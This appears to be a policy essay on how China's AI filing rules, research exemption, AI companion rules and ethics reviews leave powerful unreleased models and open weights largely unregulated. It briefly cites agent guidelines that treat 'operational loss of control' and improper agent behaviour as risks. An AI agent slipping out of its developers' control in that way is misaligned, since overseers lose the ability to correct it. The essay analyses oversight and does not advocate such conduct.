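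None of the three versions binds developers the way the filing duty does. DataGuidance describes version 1.0 as neither a mandatory law nor a national standard, and TC260 presents version 3.0 as a way to build consensus. The 2025 national emergency plan includes AI among the risks officials should prepare for, but it directs government bodies, not developers. A standards body has since issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but the newsletter AI Safety in China reports that they mention frontier risks only briefly. The newsletter also says the revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

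The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its members can do research and give advice, but the association cannot refuse a filing.

The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 come closer to an obligation. According to The Straits Times, they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it. This requirement is looser than a test that a model has to pass.

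China may be preparing a stronger measure. On 29 June 2026 Premier Li Qiang chaired a meeting of China's cabinet, the State Council, which discussed AI. The consultancy Trivium China concluded in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases", and quoted a call for better rules on ethics, testing and certification. Caixin's *Business Brief (June 30)* (2026) also mentions strict safety baselines and better testing standards. But Xinhua's English account, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), includes only a call to "uphold the bottom line of AI security", alongside plans for faster breakthroughs and very large computing clusters. Trivium's reading is plausible, but the meeting did not settle what any new tests would cover.

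Two weeks later, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a benchmark to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (answers that a model makes up). Neither is a catastrophic danger in itself. In November the CAC still described filing as a procedure under the 2023 Interim Measures.

If officials extend the filing tests to dangerous capabilities, they will probably start with misuse. Asia Society thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win support in China, and sees better prospects for cooperation against people who would use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. A content regulator's existing methods also suit misuse better, because it can treat instructions for a weapon as another kind of forbidden text.

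## Which AI systems the filing rules reach and which they miss

Better tests would help only with the systems that must be tested. Under the opinion trigger, that depends on a service's possible influence on the public. A developer doesn't have to file just because a model is unusually capable, took enormous computing power to train, or could be used to attack a power grid. The duty to file also begins only when someone offers a service, however advanced the model already is.

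A poetry bot with a few thousand users may have to go through model filing, while a system that can break into computer networks does not if its developer keeps it in-house. Influence and danger do sometimes go together, since a chatbot with 100 million users can spread a rumour quickly and is also available to more would-be attackers. *Full steam ahead* (2023), by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the filing trigger as an early form of risk-based regulation. The Interim Measures promise to manage services by category and grade, but so far the filing duty grades them only by their potential to influence the public.

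### How research dropped out of the rules

The CAC's draft of April 2023 seemed to go further. Its Article 2 applied to the "research, development, and use" of products with generative AI functions. Toner wrote in DigiChina's forum that holding researchers to the draft's standards would be ambitious and unusual. She also noticed that the remaining articles all dealt with providers of products and services, which seemed to leave research out. She wondered whether later drafts would add provisions for the stages between research and product.

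The final version resolved the contradiction by narrowing the rules' scope. Sun and Zeng compare the two texts in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and report that the new Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that research, develop or use generative AI but do not offer it as a service to the public in China. Slaughter and May call this a "pro-innovation carve-out", which covers a company's internal use of AI as well as its research.

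The rules still affect development to some extent. A company that offers a public service must take effective measures to improve its training data, and under Article 19 inspectors can demand details of the data's source, scale and type, the labelling rules and how the algorithm works. A developer that plans a public launch therefore has to consider the rules during training. But these duties don't limit how powerful a model may become, cap the size of a training run or require a developer to report one in advance.

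The filing rules have a serious weakness if the aim is to limit development. Officials can keep a finished chatbot from the public, but the rules don't let them stop the company from building a stronger model and using it to write code or do further AI research. Sun and Zeng point out that the final measures dropped the draft's fines and kept only suspension of the service. That penalty doesn't affect a developer that hasn't launched a service to the public.

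### Four cases

| System | Does it need model filing? | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Small public chatbot | Yes, in practice | Articles 2 and 17 of the Interim Measures, which set no minimum number of users |
| Powerful model used only inside its developer | No | The exemption in Article 2 |
| Enterprise service | Unclear | Article 2 may exempt it, but Article 22 counts companies that offer services through programming interfaces as providers |
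| Open weights published for download | Probably not for the publication itself | No express rule; Articles 2 and 17 apply to services |

The first two cases are fairly simple, although a small chatbot built on someone else's filed model normally needs only the lighter registration. The enterprise service is harder to classify because the final measures do not define "the public", even though the lawyers Luo and Dan had asked in the DigiChina forum whether the term meant only consumers. Sun and Zeng mention an expert opinion, published on the CAC's WeChat account, that supports both internal use and the supply of AI between organisations.

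Officials seem to be stricter in practice. Bit Wise classes chatbots and image generators available through programming interfaces as public-facing, and cites industry insiders who say officials may also include some products meant only for business customers. A model sold to a bank for its own staff probably falls outside the model filing rules, but one offered to any programmer who signs up is probably covered. In both cases, the supplier may still have to make an ordinary algorithm filing under the deep synthesis rules, as Baidu did for its business clients.

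Neither Sun and Zeng nor Bit Wise cites a rule on open weights, but under the rules' definitions, a developer doesn't have to file or register before publishing them. Article 22 defines providers as companies that offer services using generative AI, and a developer that publishes weights is releasing a file that other people run on their own machines. The CAC could read "service" more broadly, though. If the developer also runs a chatbot on the model for the Chinese public, it must file the chatbot. Another company that builds a public chatbot on the downloaded weights has its own duty to file or register.

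Chinese services offered only to users abroad also fall outside Article 2. According to Bit Wise, some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for their filing at home.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, the company had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the reinforcement learning environments in which the model practised tasks, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

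There is no sign that filing played a part in this choice. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Reuters report mentions neither the CAC nor a filing, though officials could still have had influence behind the scenes. But the published filing standard doesn't measure hacking ability, so making a model worse at hacking would do little to help a company's filing.

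The report mentions export controls that China had proposed a week earlier. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. It came from the commerce ministry, not the CAC, and would cover only transfers abroad, so a company could still train such a system and use it in China. The draft is unlikely to explain Moonshot's decision, because a company can't filter its data and retrain a large model in a week, although Moonshot may have known the draft was coming.

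Moonshot held back a dangerous ability during training, which is close to what a development limit would require. It did so voluntarily, and a competitor could make the opposite choice without breaking the filing rules. The timing of any official check matters especially for open weights, because officials can suspend a chatbot that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall model files from computers around the world. AsiaOne notes that once the files are widely distributed, the developer also has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

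### Rules with other triggers

A defender of the system could reply that officials already read the opinion trigger broadly and can write other triggers when they need them. In 2026 they wrote new triggers for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the final measures, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April and which took effect on 15 July. A provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial CAC before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider must also carry out an assessment if new technology significantly changes the service or if a security risk may affect national security or the public interest.

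These rules partly support the reply. The CAC wrote numerical thresholds into a regulation, largely because of concerns about emotional dependency and harm to children, which have little to do with political opinion. The trigger for new technology is also fairly close to one based on capability. But the thresholds are based on user numbers, and the rules exclude work assistants and scientific research. Latham & Watkins think the rules would probably also exclude internal use and research and development, because the measures again apply to services for the public. Officials could replace the user thresholds with a training compute threshold, but to cover unreleased models they would also have to drop the requirement that a service be offered to the public.

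Another set of rules does cover research. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies published measures on the ethics review of AI, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates in full. They apply to research and development that may pose ethical risks to such things as public order, life and health. The project leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside review centre if the organisation has no suitable committee. The application must describe the algorithms, the data, the tests, the expected uses, the risks and an emergency plan.

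The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. In most cases, it reviews approved work at least once a year, and it can suspend or end a project if the risks change. Its criteria include whether people can control the system and intervene in its operation. A powerful model that a developer uses only internally, which the filing rules miss, could therefore need the committee's approval.

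Geopolitechs compares this to the way governments supervise pharmaceuticals and medical research. The comparison is generous, because for most projects the body that can say no belongs to the company that wants to go ahead. Only three kinds of project need a second review by experts whom the authorities organise:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
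- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

The new list includes public opinion, as did the list of research topics in the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* of 2023. It does not clearly cover a general model with strong hacking skills. Such a model might count as a highly autonomous system, but one that only gives advice on weapons would not. Article 26 also lets projects skip the expert review if they must already go through another procedure that includes ethical requirements, such as generative AI filing. A public chatbot could therefore skip the expert review because of a filing that mainly tests its content.

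Even so, the ethics measures are the most promising existing way to limit development. The industry and science ministries can change the list as needed, so they could add very large training runs or research on self-improving models without a new law.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, gives such a step some legal backing but does not require it. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that under the new Article 20, the state is to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Later regulations can build on this article. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) reports that, before the amendment passed, a spokesman for the national legislature said it aimed to balance development and security.

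A general AI law could go further, but China does not have one. The legislature included the subject in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500. The State Council promised in its 2026 plan to speed up the work, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported in May. Caixin quotes an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, who repeated the promise on 3 November and spoke of safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI.

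"Whole life cycle" would naturally include training. Sun and Zeng point out that an earlier model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was also not limited to services for the public. But that model law is an academic proposal, and it is unclear from the official remarks whether the law would restrict any training.

### Censorship or industrial policy

The sceptical view suggests an easy explanation for these gaps, since a censor has little reason to worry about a model that nobody outside the company can use. Zhang writes that fear of losing control over public discourse has been the major driver of China's early AI regulation. That would explain why the filing requirement depends on a service's capacity to influence public opinion, and it might also explain why research is exempt.

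Feedback on the CAC's own draft may be a second cause of the exemption. The draft covered research, at least on paper, and the exemption came after companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and institutes tied to the industry ministry, had commented on it. By then six other agencies, including the planning, science and industry authorities, had joined the CAC, and the text had gained three articles that favour business. Sun and Zeng think such feedback influenced several of the changes, though they don't trace the exemption to any particular company.

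Zhang explains that the government would listen because it not only makes AI policy but also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has no strong commitment to strict rules for them. American restrictions on chip exports and a weak Chinese economy made it even less willing to slow them down. Zhang was writing before the 2026 rules on ethics and AI companions, but officials since then have still promised support for innovation alongside safety.

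The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of the exemption, since a censor and an industry ministry could both accept it. The AI companion rules allow a better comparison. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, discusses the December 2025 draft, which would have barred companies from training on users' conversations without separate consent. Ding expected companies to resist this. He also predicted that the drafters would weaken a clause requiring training data to reflect core socialist values, because it would be very hard to enforce.

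According to Latham & Watkins's summary, the final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information in the conversations, so companies gained access to more data. It still requires training data to comply with core socialist values. Two clauses are thin evidence, but they suggest that the government gives way more readily on what companies need to build their models than on what the models may generate.

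If China lacks limits on AI development in large part because of industrial policy, taking AI oversight away from the CAC would not necessarily produce them, since the most likely replacements include the ministries responsible for promoting the industry. Zhang warns that lenient regulation could fall behind the technology and lead to accidents "and even disasters". That danger would remain even if China abolished censorship.

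The government has also chosen to be lenient. Zhang writes that between 2020 and 2022 it brought cases against China's largest technology companies and punished them much faster than American or European regulators could have. In Zhang's account, the harms of AI had not yet become an immediate or significant threat to social and political stability. If the leadership came to see them as such a threat, the government could tighten the rules just as quickly.
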